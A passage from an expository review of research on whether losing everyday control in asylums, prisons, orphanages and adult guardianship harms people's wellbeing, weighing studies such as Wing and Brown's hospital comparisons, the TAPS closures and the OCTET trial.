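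Later research with far more people found a smaller effect. *Job Strain as a Risk Factor for Coronary Heart Disease* (Kivimäki, Nyberg and colleagues, 2012) combined data from 13 European cohorts with nearly 200,000 workers. Those with job strain, meaning high demands and little control, had a 23% higher risk of heart disease. Excluding cases from the first few years did not weaken the association, so undiagnosed heart disease probably had not caused the strain. The increase was 43% in studies with previously published results on job strain but only 16% in the others, which suggests that earlier reports had exaggerated the risk. These figures also reflect high demands as well as low control, whereas a comfortable life run by others would presumably involve few demands.

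Studies of perceived control address survival more directly. Turiano, Chapman and colleagues (2014), in *Perceived Control Reduces Mortality Risk at Low, Not High, Education Levels*, followed about 6,000 American adults for 14 years. Among people with little education, those who felt more in control of their lives were less likely to die, even after adjustment for health and depressed mood, but there was no such relation among well-educated people. A sense of control may help poorer people look after themselves in difficult circumstances, while money and good medical care may protect others regardless of how much control they feel they have. But among people with little education, those who feel in control may also have steadier work, safer homes and fewer early signs of illness, which a survey can only partly record.

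## What long confinement does in asylums and prisons

Asylums and prisons take more control from people than most nursing homes do, often from people with decades left to live. In the mid-twentieth century, psychiatrists noticed that many patients who had spent years in large mental hospitals were apathetic, did only what staff told them and no longer wanted to leave. Some suspected that the hospital as well as the illness had caused this, which would mean that people who lose control over their daily lives may eventually stop wanting it back.

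### Goffman's total institution

*Extracts from Erving Goffman*, which includes parts of the sociologist's 1961 book *Asylums*, defines a total institution as a place where many people in a similar situation live and work together under formal administration, cut off from wider society for a long time. Inmates sleep, work and spend their free time in one place under one authority, whereas most people do these things in different places, with different companions and under different authorities. Inmates do almost everything in a large group whose members the staff treat alike. Officials impose the timetable, and every activity is part of a single plan meant to fulfil the institution's official aims. A farming family may also live and work in one place, but nobody organises its members in this way.

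The definition covers old people's homes, mental hospitals, prisons, barracks, boarding schools and monasteries. These places differ greatly in comfort and in whether people chose to enter them, so they may not all do the same harm.

Newcomers lose social roles as well as daily choices. They stop being employees, neighbours or active parents because they are inside around the clock. Some of this loss is permanent, since they cannot later make up the years they did not spend studying, courting or raising children. Preserved Stories' *In Asylums (1961) Goffman analyzes the inner workings of total institutions* quotes a list of admission procedures in which staff take a life history, then photograph, weigh and fingerprint the new inmate. Goffman calls the humiliations of entry a mortification of the self, and adds that staff often inflict them unintentionally.

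Goffman describes two ways that inmates adjust. In primary adjustment, they do what the institution requires and become the kind of member it expects. In secondary adjustment, they use forbidden means or pursue forbidden ends. For example, patients found "free places" that staff rarely supervised, where the mood was relaxed and they felt they were their own masters. Some went there only to get away from the crowded wards. These patients had not become apathetic, since they went to some trouble for a short period of self-determination.

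Chow and Priebe (2013), in *Understanding psychiatric institutionalization*, report that Goffman did the fieldwork for *Asylums* in 1955 and 1956 at a federal hospital in Washington with more than 7,000 inmates, and tried to experience their world as they did. This method can reveal how rules work in practice and what patients do when no nurse is watching. However, Goffman did not measure reactions in a random sample of patients, so we cannot tell how common any reaction was. Showing that the hospital caused these reactions would also require a comparison with similar patients living elsewhere. Tyrer (2018), in *The Importance of Nidotherapy and Environmental Change*, calls the book the most damning of the many qualitative studies that criticised mental hospitals.

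Some of Goffman's observations also make patients' apathy harder to interpret. Newly admitted patients might avoid conversation because they were ashamed to be there, so a silent patient had not necessarily lost the will to act. Other patients sometimes faked bizarre symptoms so that student nurses would not be disappointed by sane behavior.

### Institutional neurosis and institutionalism

The psychiatrist Russell Barton treated the apathy of long-stay patients as an illness in its own right. In *Institutional Neurosis* (1976), he describes patients who lacked initiative, were submissive and lost interest in anything that was not personal or immediate. Some showed no resentment even at harsh or unfair orders. *Institutional Neurosis* (1979), a Malaysian journal article citing Barton's account, adds that patients neglected their personal habits and were resigned to nothing ever changing.

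Barton considered the cause uncertain but associated the condition with eight factors:

- loss of contact with the outside world
- enforced idleness
- brutality, browbeating and teasing
- bossy staff
- loss of friends, possessions and personal events
- drugs
- the atmosphere of the ward
- loss of prospects outside

Of Barton's factors, only the bossiness of staff is mainly about who makes decisions. Barton proposed a remedy for each factor, and the one for idleness was a timetable of useful work, recreation and social events for 14 hours a day, seven days a week. A patient on this timetable would be busy and have company, but might not make any more decisions than before.

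Another psychiatrist, John Wing, preferred the term institutionalism. According to Chow and Priebe, Wing thought the damage depended on the social pressures of the institution, how long the patient was exposed to them, and how vulnerable the patient was beforehand. Poor education or difficulty with hearing, speech or movement may make people more susceptible. The same problems make it harder to find work and friends outside, so these patients may also have had better reasons to stay.

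Wing (1962) studied random samples of men with schizophrenia who had been in two London hospitals for at least two years, to test the effect of length of stay. The men who had stayed longest were the least interested in leaving, even after Wing allowed for age and symptoms. Their symptoms were no worse than those of men with shorter stays, and their behaviour on the ward differed on only one item. Long confinement therefore seemed to weaken patients' wish to leave more than it worsened their illness, although Wing could not rule out rapid deterioration in the first two years.

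Wing compared different men at one time rather than following the same men to see whether they became indifferent to leaving. Patients who are keen to leave are more likely to have left already, so those who remain after twenty years would be a reluctant group even if nobody's attitude had changed. *The nature of institutionalism in mental hospitals* (Wing, 1970) nevertheless treats gradual acceptance of life outside the community as central to institutionalism.

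A patient can be reluctant to leave without being apathetic. Chow and Priebe describe Samuel, who spent 36 years in a large hospital in Northern Ireland, the first 25 as an involuntary patient. He then refused discharge because he was happy with his life. In his last ten years there, he went to church regularly and did gardening and other odd jobs for fellow churchgoers. By Wing's measure he would look institutionalised, but he kept up friendships and work outside the hospital.

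### Three hospitals compared

Wing and the sociologist George Brown studied women with schizophrenia in three English hospitals from 1960 to 1968. They rated each woman's symptoms and recorded how she lived. In *SCHIZOPHRENIA*, a review of their book, Carstairs (1971) lists measures including whether she had kept personal possessions, how often she had contact with staff, how often she moved between places during the day, and what she did while awake.

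Csipke, Flach and colleagues (2013), in *Inpatient care 50 years after the process of deinstitutionalisation*, report that patients in two of the three hospitals spent four or five hours a day off the ward, mostly working, while patients in the other spent only about an hour off it. The table shows how strongly each symptom correlated with the time patients spent doing nothing.

| Symptom | Correlation with time doing nothing |
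|---|---|
| Social withdrawal | 0.63 |
| Flat emotions | 0.49 |
| Little speech | 0.47 |
| Incoherent speech | 0.13 |
| Delusions | −0.08 |

Idleness was linked to withdrawal but hardly at all to delusions and incoherence. If the sickest patients had simply done the least, it should have been linked to all three. This fits the idea that having little to do makes people withdrawn. But withdrawn patients may also refuse activities, and a nurse who sees a woman sitting alone all afternoon could count her as both idle and withdrawn.

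Wing and Brown therefore went back to see whether patients changed when their surroundings did. *Changes in patients and environment, 1960–1964* (Wing, 1970) reports that they repeated the measurements at two hospitals in 1962 and at all three in 1964. They usually got the ratings from different nurses, and did not look at their earlier notes before making new observations. They predicted that withdrawal, flat emotions and poor speech would improve in patients whose surroundings had improved, that delusions and similar symptoms would improve less, and that attitudes to leaving would stay the same.

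Life in all three hospitals became less impoverished between 1960 and 1964, and the patients became less withdrawn and less emotionally flat. According to Csipke and colleagues, the best predictor of improvement was a fall in the time a patient spent doing nothing. Carstairs adds that neither medication nor patients' original condition explained why those with richer daily lives improved more. Earlier reforms might have worked only because staff became more hopeful, but Carstairs doubts that this effect could last for years.

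However, the hospitals did not choose at random whose lives to enrich, so staff may have offered more work to women who were already recovering. Wing (1970), in *Institutionalism and schizophrenia*, concludes that the environment produced a substantial proportion, though by no means all, of long-stay patients' problems. Curson, Pantelis and colleagues (1992), in *Institutionalism and Schizophrenia 30 Years on*, say that the causal relationship Wing and Brown found was weak and limited to some of the patients. They found a much weaker association in a fourth hospital in 1990.

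The study is also limited as evidence about control, because a woman whom staff send to a workshop every morning is less idle but has not decided anything. As in the refugee camps, people may have benefited from having something to do even though others had arranged it.

Milieu therapy, once popular in mental hospitals, increased patients' control more directly. Staff gave patients responsibilities, met them as equals and encouraged them to make decisions. Tyrer reports that the best published studies compared wards with and without this treatment, and found either no difference in outcomes or better results from behavioural treatment. Most of the research was poor, so it could have missed a benefit, but these studies don't support the idea that patients were apathetic mainly because they had too little control.

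### Prisons and everyday decisions

Prisonization is the prison counterpart of institutionalism. Solbakken, Bergvik and Wynn (2023), in *Beliefs about mental health in incarcerated males*, define it as the changes in how prisoners think, feel and behave as they absorb the norms of prison life into their habits. Staff in a closed prison typically decide when a prisoner can leave his cell, eat and phone his family. Even a small request may require a form and a long wait.

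Psychologists disagree about how much of prisoners' distress comes from prison. *The Psychological Effects of Imprisonment* (Lanciano, de Leonardis and Curci, 2022) describes deprivation models, which attribute the distress to the loss of liberty, autonomy and security, and importation models, which attribute it to problems prisoners bring with them. Most researchers could accept a combination of the two, since prison is stressful but does not affect everyone equally. The paper also cites research on men serving long sentences which suggests that prisoners can regain initiative while in prison. Most of these men stopped merely reacting to their situation and learned to use their time productively.

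Solbakken and colleagues interviewed 15 men in three prisons in northern Norway. The men coped by concentrating on whatever gave them meaning and some autonomy, such as writing songs. Some had come to value small things more, including choosing and ordering their own groceries each week. Three doubted that they could live independently after release. These doubts are what we would expect from prisonization, but about a third of the men had spent most of their adult lives in institutions and had little or no experience of work, so some may never have learned to live independently.

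*Dropout, Autonomy and Reintegration in Spain* (Añaños, García-Vita and colleagues, 2020) reports a survey of 310 women from 31 Spanish prisons who were serving the later part of their sentences on temporary release. Two thirds had left school before they were 18. These women reported difficulty making decisions, planning for the future, handling paperwork and looking for jobs, but thought they were good at taking orders, keeping to timetables and working in a team.

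Years of obeying a timetable might well produce these strengths and weaknesses. But the researchers questioned the women only once and did not compare them with similar women who had never been to prison. Many had been poor and unemployed before their sentences, and someone who left school at 12 may have struggled with forms and planning all along. To show that prison reduces initiative, researchers would need to test the same people on arrival and again months later, alongside a similar group outside prison.

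### Stricter and freer regimes

Norway's prisons are supposed to take away liberty but otherwise resemble life outside. Yet Solbakken and colleagues cite research that found prisoners' quality of life there to be comparable with that in other countries. Humane conditions may still make a difference. Norway imprisons only 56 people per 100,000, and an estimated 92% of its prisoners have at least one mental disorder, so they may be more troubled than the average prisoner elsewhere. Many also spend long periods in isolation, which the government considers a central problem.

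Comparisons within prison systems avoid some of these differences. Lanciano and colleagues describe a study that looked at the climate of each prison unit and each prisoner's own view of it. Prisoners who felt safe, had good relations with other prisoners and felt more autonomous had higher wellbeing. Individual perceptions explained more of the variation in wellbeing than the views shared within a unit. Perceived control may therefore matter more than the official regime, but contented prisoners may also notice their remaining freedoms more.

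Some regimes give prisoners a collective say in decisions. Grendon, an English prison, has long been a therapeutic community, in which staff and residents share information and make many decisions together. Tyrer has little doubt that its prisoners benefit, but notes that Grendon selects them and they might have done well anyway. The first randomised trial of such a community took place in a day hospital, with 70 patients who had personality disorders. Compared with patients in ordinary day care, those in the community spent no fewer days in hospital, but after two years they were less aggressive and more satisfied with their care. The trial supports shared decisions to some extent, but day patients go home in the evening and have far more control than prisoners.

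### From lost decisions to apathy

Goffman, Barton and Wing emphasize different things, but their accounts suggest a common process in which people lose control over everyday decisions and become apathetic. Researchers have observed some steps in this process and inferred others.

| Proposed step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Staff take over daily decisions | Observed in hospitals and prisons |
| Inmates lose work, roles and outside contacts | Observed in hospitals and prisons |
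| They stop choosing and planning because it changes nothing | Inferred |
| They lose confidence and practical skills | Former and current inmates report difficulties, but the decline is inferred |
| They stop wanting to leave | Observed more often in longer-stay patients, but the change over time is inferred |
| They become apathetic and withdrawn | Observed, but the link is with idleness, and the role of lost decisions is inferred |

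The idea that powerlessness makes people give up resembles the original theory of learned helplessness. The revised theory instead attributes passivity to prolonged harm, which was common in asylums, as Barton's list shows. Brutality and isolation could therefore have made patients passive in a way that a kind and comfortable institution would not. Chow and Priebe, however, describe the psychiatrist Ernest Gruenberg's view that excessive protection by staff or relatives could also cause people to lose their normal roles. His view would apply to comfortable custody too, but the hospital studies did not test kindness and control separately.

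Studies of patients who left hospital suggest that lost skills and apathy may have different causes. Chow and Priebe report that, in studies in London and Berlin, discharged long-stay patients were more satisfied with their living conditions, made friends and gained domestic skills, but their clinical condition and problems with social behaviour did not change.

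## Separating lost autonomy from neglect, stigma and illness

*Predictors of Psychosocial Functioning Among Long-stay Schizophrenia Patients*, a recent study from a Malaysian mental hospital, illustrates how hard it is to tell how an institution has affected its residents. The long-stay patients averaged 70 on a 100-point scale of how well people manage daily tasks, relationships and work, while a sample of patients living in the community averaged 84 in another study. The Malaysian paper treats the gap as a sign of what prolonged hospitalisation does. But patients who manage well tend to go home, so those who remain would score lower even if the hospital harmed nobody.

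Researchers call this confounding by severity of illness. Following the same people as they enter or leave an institution solves only part of the problem, because they usually gain or lose company, activity and social standing at the same time as control. But each possible cause should produce different effects.

| Possible main cause | What should happen |
|---|---|
| Illness or earlier disadvantage | Similar people outside have the same problems, and leaving changes little |
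| Too little company and activity | People improve when they have more to do, even if staff still decide what |
| Poor or harsh care | People improve with more or better staff, even under close supervision |
| Stigma | People stay isolated after leaving unless their neighbours' attitudes change |
| Lost control | People improve when they can decide more, even if care and company stay the same |

Several causes can operate at once. Some damage may also be permanent, so staying may have harmed even a patient who does not improve after leaving.

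### Patients who left and patients who stayed

*Institutionalization and the Defects of Schizophrenia* (Johnstone, Owens and colleagues, 1981) compared 120 people with schizophrenia who had left hospital five to nine years earlier with 510 inpatients. It found no difference in behaviour or symptoms after allowing for age and length of illness. This included negative symptoms, such as withdrawal and flat emotions, which Barton and Wing had blamed partly on hospitals. The inpatients did worse on cognitive tests, although Chow and Priebe's review mistakenly reports that they did not. Johnstone and colleagues concluded that the problems are part of the illness itself and that any effects of the institution are relatively small.

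Katona (1982), in a letter also titled *Institutionalization and the Defects of Schizophrenia*, objected that nurses had rated the inpatients' behaviour while relatives had rated the discharged patients', so similar scores might hide a real difference. Katona also thought one would expect the cognitive gap if hospitals had kept the patients too disabled to leave.

Johnstone and colleagues replied that interviewers had completed every rating, using information from whoever regularly looked after the patient. They added that selection should have favoured the discharged patients, because doctors had judged them fit to leave. These patients had presumably been doing better than those who stayed, but had since lost that advantage in everything except cognition.

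People who left hospital still declined, which is a good argument against the idea that hospitals caused most of the damage. It is a weaker argument about the effects of losing control, because someone who moves from a ward to a relative's home may be just as idle and lonely there, and may have little more control than before.

*Institutionalisation and the Outcome of Functional Psychoses*, by Calvert and other members of Johnstone's team, also compared inpatients with different illnesses. Long-stay patients with manic-depressive psychosis (now called bipolar disorder) differed from those with schizophrenia in symptoms and behaviour, but the two groups were equally impaired on cognitive tests. The symptoms therefore seem to depend on the illness. Hospital life could explain the shared cognitive impairment, but so could hospitals' tendency to keep people with poor cognition, whatever their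 diagnosis.

When Curson and colleagues used Wing and Brown's measures in a fourth hospital in 1990, they found patients about as ill as those of 1960. The hospital had far more nurses per patient, yet its patients were idler than those in the least stimulating of the three earlier hospitals. Four fifths of them did nothing for more than five hours a day. If idleness were a major cause of withdrawal, they should have been worse off than the patients of 1960, but treatment may have improved since then and hidden the harm.

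Curson and colleagues also found that patients' reluctance to leave was unrelated to how long they had stayed. This contradicts Wing's finding, one of the main reasons for thinking that confinement gradually removes the wish to leave.

### The closure of two London hospitals

The most thorough evidence comes from the Team for the Assessment of Psychiatric Services (TAPS), which studied the closure of Friern and Claybury, two large hospitals in north London, from 1985 to 1998. The team assessed long-stay patients in hospital and again after they moved out, mostly to staffed houses with about eight residents.

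Anderson, Dayson and colleagues (1993), in *The TAPS Project. 13*, matched 278 of the discharged patients individually with similar patients who stayed. After a year, those who had left had more varied social contacts and counted more of them as friends. Their new homes allowed them more autonomy in every respect the researchers measured, and they were more likely to want to remain where they were. *Quality of life of long-stay patients discharged from two psychiatric institutions* compared 494 leavers with 279 patients who stayed. It found no difference in death rates and no harm to leavers' mental state or behaviour, and only six leavers became homeless.

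*The TAPS Project* (Leff, Trieman and colleagues, 2000) reports outcomes after five years. The homes had an average of 10 rules, compared with 26 on the wards. Patients valued the greater freedom, and 84% wanted to stay in their present home. Yet their symptoms and social behaviour still had not changed, as Chow and Priebe mention, and most patients still had impoverished social lives. If strict rules had been keeping patients withdrawn and disturbed, removing more than half of the rules should have made some difference.

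An earlier TAPS report, *The TAPS Project. 22* (Leff, Thornicroft and colleagues, 1994), is more favourable. It followed 114 patients and found that their negative symptoms improved between the first and fifth years after discharge, while their appreciation of their freedom continued to grow. These patients were among the first to leave, and staff had discharged the most able first, so they may have had more capacity to recover. *EPA guidance on assessment of negative symptoms in schizophrenia*, from the European Psychiatric Association, says it is unclear whether any such improvement comes from leaving hospital or from the programmes patients join afterwards.

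*Outcomes for Long-Term Patients One Year After Discharge From a Psychiatric Hospital* tested whether discharge reverses institutionalism. It compared 60 people who had left Cane Hill, a London hospital, with 131 matched patients who remained at two others, Friern and Claybury. They were mostly elderly and had spent an average of about 30 years in hospital. A year after the move, the leavers' symptoms were no better than those of the patients who stayed, and their behaviour was almost the same. Their friendships had improved somewhat, but so had those of the patients still in hospital. Without the comparison group, this improvement would have been attributed to the move.

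At least 85% of the leavers preferred their new homes to the hospital, and 40% had noticed positive changes in themselves, while 4% had noticed negative ones. These opinions are evidence about wellbeing that symptom scales would miss. They are less clear as evidence about control, because the new homes were also better furnished and more homelike, and ratings of restrictions on activities, meals and personal possessions had not changed significantly.

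One year may also be too short to reverse the effects of thirty years in an institution. *Long-term outcome of state hospital patients discharged into structured community residential settings* reports that, an average of seven and a half years after moving to group homes, patients had improved in cognitive and social functioning, and 94% preferred life in the community. Over that time, though, new treatments and the support in the homes could have helped as much as freedom did.

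### Neighbours and staff

Two smaller parts of the TAPS research each changed one of the rival causes but left patients' control much the same. In the first, which concerned stigma, Leff and colleagues studied two staffed homes for former long-stay patients in adjacent districts of south London, and ran an education campaign about mental illness for the neighbours of one home. Those neighbours became less afraid, and some visited the residents or invited them round. The residents' social networks grew, while the networks of residents in the other home did not. With only one street in each condition, a few unusually sociable neighbours could have produced the result. But it suggests that some of the isolation people suffer after leaving an institution comes from how others see them, and that it can ease without any change in how much control they have over their lives.

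The second concerned staffing. Shortly before Friern closed, 72 patients seemed too disturbed for ordinary staffed homes, so they moved to four units with up to 1.7 staff per patient. Three of the units were in hospital grounds. Little changed in the first year. Over the next four years, problem behaviours fell by more than half, everyday skills improved, and 40% of the group moved on to ordinary community homes. There was no comparison group, but patients who had been in hospital for years are unlikely to have improved this much by chance. Because they improved under close supervision, poor care seems a more likely cause of their earlier problems than lost control.

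Closing an institution doesn't always give people more freedom. Short-stay patients preferred Friern's old admission wards to the general hospitals that replaced them, because Friern had extensive grounds where they could walk. The new units stood on busy central streets with no space around them.

### Reviews of people who moved out

McPherson, Krotofil and Killaspy (2018), in *Mental health supported accommodation services*, reviewed 82 papers, 28 of them about people who had left large mental hospitals. Most of the eight papers that measured these people's quality of life found that it was stable after the move. Symptoms improved or did not get worse. The exceptions were mainly people who moved to restrictive settings. In the two strongest studies, quality of life fell significantly among patients who went to psychiatric nursing homes. Some studies also found that such patients' symptoms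 or social adjustment got worse.

This is the pattern we would expect if losing control lowered wellbeing. Because the studies measured change over time, it can't be fully explained by nursing homes admitting people who were already unhappy. But the homes may well have admitted people who were about to decline. Doctors send patients to nursing homes when they expect them to need more care, and those patients will often get worse wherever they live.

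The same review covers people who had been homeless, including some in Housing First programmes, which provide a permanent home immediately and emphasise the person's choice in every aspect of treatment. In one randomised trial, quality of life at first improved more among Housing First participants than among people receiving the usual services, but there was no difference after two years. Another study found that people with more choice over their living environment later had a better quality of life, though the link was weak. Choice may therefore have a small benefit of its own, but it is hard to separate from the benefit of a home in programmes that provide both.

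*A Systematic Review of Outcomes for People With Intellectual Disabilities* (Rubenstein, Glasby and colleagues, 2026) covers 27 British studies of people with intellectual disabilities and autistic people who had left long-stay hospitals. These conditions are lifelong, so improvement after a move is less likely to be recovery that would have happened anyway. Outcomes generally improved, but some soon levelled off and they rarely reached the level of comparable groups. In one study of 109 people, behaviour, skills and quality of life hardly changed over two years, but the people reported feeling less depressed and more satisfied with where they lived. In another study, of 118 people, risks from poor diet and unintended weight change increased after the move.

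Most of these studies relied on staff and did not meaningfully include residents' own views, a serious weakness if the question is how people feel about having more control. Rubenstein and colleagues also did not grade the quality of the studies systematically. They cite an earlier review which found that most people still lacked choice and control after they moved. If so, we would expect only modest improvements even if control matters a great deal, because many people had just moved from a large institution to a small one.

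### Two randomised trials

The Bucharest Early Intervention Project, led by Charles Nelson, Nathan Fox and Charles Zeanah, randomly assigned 136 young children in Romanian orphanages to move to foster families or remain in institutional care. The orphanages were understaffed, and the children got little individual attention. At four and a half, those assigned to foster care had an average IQ of 81, compared with 73 for the others, and fewer anxiety and depressive disorders. Because the assignment was random, the children's backgrounds and initial health can't easily explain these differences, which suggests that institutions can do serious harm.

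Lost autonomy in the adult sense can hardly explain why children did better in foster families than in orphanages, because a two-year-old in a foster family doesn't run her own life either. The settings differed mainly in care and stimulation. But neglect and lack of control are not completely separate even here. When a baby cries and a foster mother comes, the baby has changed what happens to it. In an orphanage where staff feed and change everyone on a schedule, crying makes much less difference. Some of the benefit of good care in infancy may therefore come from this contingency between the baby's actions and what follows, which the trial could not separate from affection, conversation and play.

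A British trial varied the power that doctors held over patients while keeping care similar. In England and Wales, a community treatment order lets doctors set conditions for a patient who leaves compulsory hospital treatment, and recall the patient to hospital. Burns, Rugkåsa and colleagues (2013), in *Community treatment orders for patients with psychosis (OCTET)*, randomly assigned patients to leave hospital either on such an order or on a short period of leave, after which they would normally become voluntary patients. *Community treatment orders*, an account of the trial's design, explains that, to isolate the effect of the order, the researchers asked clinical teams to offer both groups similar levels of contact.

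The typical patient in the first group spent 183 days under compulsion after leaving hospital, compared with 8 days in the second. Within a year, 36% of each group had returned to hospital. The 95% confidence interval for the relative risk ran from 0.75 to 1.33, so if 36 in 100 patients return without an order, the true figure with an order could be between 27 and 48. *Cost and quality-of-life impacts of community treatment orders (CTOs)*, the trial's economic evaluation, found no evidence that the orders improved quality of life.

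Curtis (2014), in *OCTET does not demonstrate a lack of effectiveness for community treatment orders*, argues that the OCTET trial included the wrong patients and that their psychiatrists were unlikely to have used the orders assertively. Participants had to consent to taking part, which probably excluded some of those who most resented compulsion. But Rugkåsa, Yeeles and colleagues (2016), in *Recall of patients on community treatment orders over three years*, found that doctors did use their powers under the orders, recalling 40% of 198 patients to hospital at least once over 36 months.

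OCTET was designed to test whether compulsion prevents relapse, and readmission is a crude guide to how people feel. People's legal status can also differ from how controlled they feel. In research that Chow and Priebe describe, about a third of voluntary patients felt coerced into hospital, and half of these still felt coerced into treatment a month later, while many involuntary patients later thought their admission had been justified. Patients in both arms of OCTET had recently been in hospital against their will and knew it could happen again, so the difference in how free they felt may have been much smaller than the gap between 183 days and 8 days suggests.

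### How much of the harm comes from lost control

The table sets out what differed in the main comparisons and what stayed roughly the same.

| Study | What differed | What stayed similar | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johnstone and colleagues | Living in hospital or outside | Diagnosis, with age and length of illness adjusted for | Similar symptoms and behaviour, but worse cognition in hospital |
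| Curson and colleagues | Hospital and decade, with more nurses but more idleness | Diagnosis and measures | Similar severity of illness |
| Anderson and colleagues | Freedom, housing and company | Patients' characteristics, by matching | More friends and greater wish to stay |
| Leff and colleagues, neighbours | Neighbours' attitudes | Type of home | Larger social networks |
| Leff and colleagues, disturbed patients | Number of staff | Close supervision | Fewer behaviour problems |
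| Bucharest project | Care, stimulation and family life | Children's backgrounds, by random assignment | Higher IQ and fewer emotional disorders |
| Burns and colleagues | Legal power over patients | Clinical contact | Similar readmission rates |

None of these studies gave adults in an institution more everyday control for years while keeping their staff, company and activities the same. The nursing home experiments came closer, but they were small, and the most famous assigned whole floors rather than individual residents to each condition. We therefore cannot say what percentage of the harm comes from the loss of control.

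Lost autonomy probably explains little of the patients' psychotic symptoms, which changed little when they gained freedom, or of their severe behaviour problems, which improved under close supervision. Its role in apathy and withdrawal is uncertain, because the five-year results conflict and decades in hospital may do damage that freedom cannot repair. The evidence for a larger role is strongest for how people feel about their own lives. Former patients consistently preferred the freer places, and those in the 1994 TAPS report valued their freedom more after five years, when the novelty of a new house should have worn off, than after one.

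## Adult guardianship and supported decision-making

Under guardianship, a court gives someone else the legal power to run an adult's affairs, but the adult may go on living in the same house with the same relatives. This can be a much smaller change than leaving a hospital, which alters a patient's housing, company and staff along with their freedom. Comparing people with and without guardians could therefore show what losing control does by itself, but the existing comparisons are weak. Courts appoint guardians for people who already differ from others, and surveys have mostly covered what these people get to choose and seldom how they feel.

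In testimony to a US Senate committee, Shogren (2023) gives the often-cited figure of 1.3 million American adults under guardianship, but according to Justice in Aging's *Guardianship Data Reform*, the true total is unclear.

### How a guardian gains power

Legal capacity is the power to make decisions that the law recognises, such as signing a contract, buying a house or choosing an heir. Under a rule that *Dementia, Treatment Decisions, and the UN Convention* traces back to Roman times, people must have some mental capacity, meaning the ability to make decisions, before the law grants them this power.

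A guardianship case usually begins when a relative, social worker or hospital asks a court to find that an adult cannot manage her own affairs. If the judge agrees, the guardian may gain power over her money, home and medical treatment. The adult may also lose the right to vote or travel, and may need the guardian's approval to marry, sign a lease or get a driving licence. The details vary by place. *Turning Rights into Reality*, a 2019 report by the National Council on Disability, a US federal agency, contrasts Connecticut, which restricts a guardian's power to have an organ removed, with New York, where a guardian of someone with a developmental disability could make "any and all health care decisions". New York also did not require a hearing in such cases. Where hearings take place, the person may not have a lawyer. *Guardianship* (Hamre and Nord, 2023) reports that only 2% had one at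 hearings in Indiana.

A full (or plenary) order transfers nearly all legal decisions, usually until a court ends it. A limited order transfers only some, such as control of a bank account. A temporary order covers an emergency or another fixed period. Regan and Springer (1977), in *Protective Services for the Elderly*, proposed a 72-hour order so that a court could prevent immediate harm without permanently removing someone's rights.

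Limited guardianship orders can be much broader in practice than on paper. Michigan's law for people with developmental disabilities favours partial guardianship, which expires after five years at most. But people who knew the system told the National Council on Disability that courts in some counties never ordered it. One advocate described a partial order that preserved only rights such as choosing one's own clothes.

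### Best interests and substituted judgment

Suppose a man with dementia wants to go on living alone in his own house, where he has fallen twice. A guardian who follows the best-interests standard asks what would be best for him, and may well move him to a care home. A guardian who follows substituted judgment asks what he would have chosen if he could still weigh the risks. If he always said he would rather die at home, this guardian should try to keep him there.

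The guardian decides under either standard, so the fisherman regains no objective control. But he is more likely to endorse a decision based on his own values, and self-determination theory predicts that a decision he endorses would do less harm to his wellbeing. Substituted judgment is harder to apply to someone who has had a severe intellectual disability from birth and has never expressed settled views about where to live. The guardian may then have little to rely on except her own idea of a good life.

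### How supported decision-making works

In supported decision-making, people keep their legal capacity and choose others to help them use it. For example, a woman with Down syndrome who wants to rent a flat might sign an agreement that names her brother as her supporter for decisions about housing. A Florida Senate bill analysis (2022) lists what such a supporter may do. Her brother can collect the records and information she needs, and see her personal information as far as the agreement allows. He can explain the options, including what each would require of her and what might go wrong. She then decides, and he can help her tell the landlord. He cannot sign the lease for her or veto her choice.

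A woman whose brother helps her make decisions may depend on him as heavily as she would on a guardian, so supported decision-making does little for her independence. It does protect her objective control, because she can ignore his advice or replace him.

### The dispute over Article 12

The UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities came into force in 2008. Article 12 requires countries to recognise that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others, and to support those who need help to use it. According to *Best interests, benefit, will and preference*, the committee that monitors the Convention went further in 2014, telling countries to replace substitute decision-making, in which someone else decides, with supported decision-making. It also ruled out poor mental capacity as a reason for denying anyone legal capacity. *Dementia, Treatment Decisions,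 and the UN Convention* calls the committee's reading "particularly radical". *Legal capacity, mental capacity and supported decision-making*, an account of a 2018 panel discussion, notes continuing uncertainty about what Article 12 means.

The committee argues that people with disabilities should have the same right to choose as other adults, who keep that right even when they take advice, misunderstand contracts or make ruinous choices. *The United Nations convention on the rights of persons with disabilities, neuroscience* explains that, on this view, people are entitled to full legal personhood however limited their ability to make decisions.

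Differences between states also provide a practical argument for abolishing guardianship instead of reforming it. In 2017–18, the share of surveyed adults with intellectual or developmental disabilities who had guardians ranged from 5% in Delaware to 89% in Nebraska. States choose whom to survey, which exaggerates some of the differences. Missouri's figure was above 80%, but a broader count by the state found about 50%. Still, people's disabilities are unlikely to differ enough between states to explain such a range, so many people probably have guardians they would not have had in another state. If courts can remove legal capacity, they may keep doing so out of habit, even if the law allows it only as a last resort.

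The best argument for keeping some substitute decisions is that some people cannot form or communicate a choice. If a woman with advanced dementia needs an operation and shows no sign of understanding the question, somebody else will decide. Calling that person a supporter would not give her any more control, and could make it harder to hold them to account. The committee says others should then follow the best interpretation of her will and preferences. This is close to substituted judgment, so the two sides differ less on such cases than you would expect from their language.

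People who oppose all substitute decisions and people who would allow a few disagree more about those who clearly want something dangerous. Regan and Springer describe Miss B., a 75-year-old diabetic with ulcerated legs who lived in filth with 14 starving dogs and refused medical care. Her mental abilities were unusually well preserved, but she denied the state of her home. Opponents of all substitute decisions would keep offering her help and accept that she might die refusing it. Those who would allow a few could argue that a short period of forced treatment might save her life and leave her able to make many more decisions. Families also worry about exploitation. In The Maine Monitor's *The decision that can last a lifetime*, some relatives call full guardianship essential to protect disabled adults from scams and abuse.

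### People with and without guardians

Evidence on wellbeing matters for the practical argument, but the equality argument does not depend on whether guardianship makes people unhappy. National Core Indicators' *What Do NCI Data Tell Us About People With IDD* (2021) reports an American survey of adults with intellectual and developmental disabilities who used public services in 2018–19. Just over half had guardians. The table shows the percentage of people with and without guardians who made various decisions.

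| Decision | With a guardian | Without a guardian |
|---|---|---|
| Where to live | 46.0% | 68.5% |
| Whom to live with | 33.8% | 55.5% |
| Daily schedule | 80.1% | 89.8% |
| What to buy with spending money | 86.7% | 94.1% |

Most people with guardians still made everyday decisions, and the gaps were largest for decisions about home. But the survey questions in the table measure control, so they cannot show whether having less of it made anyone less happy.

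Selection could also produce gaps of this size. Imagine 100 people with mild disabilities, 80% of whom choose where they live, and 100 with severe disabilities, 40% of whom do. Guardianship makes no difference to these percentages. If courts appoint guardians for 20 people in the first group and 80 in the second, the results will be:

with a guardian: (20 × 0.8 + 80 × 0.4) / 100 = 48%

without a guardian: (80 × 0.8 + 20 × 0.4) / 100 = 72%

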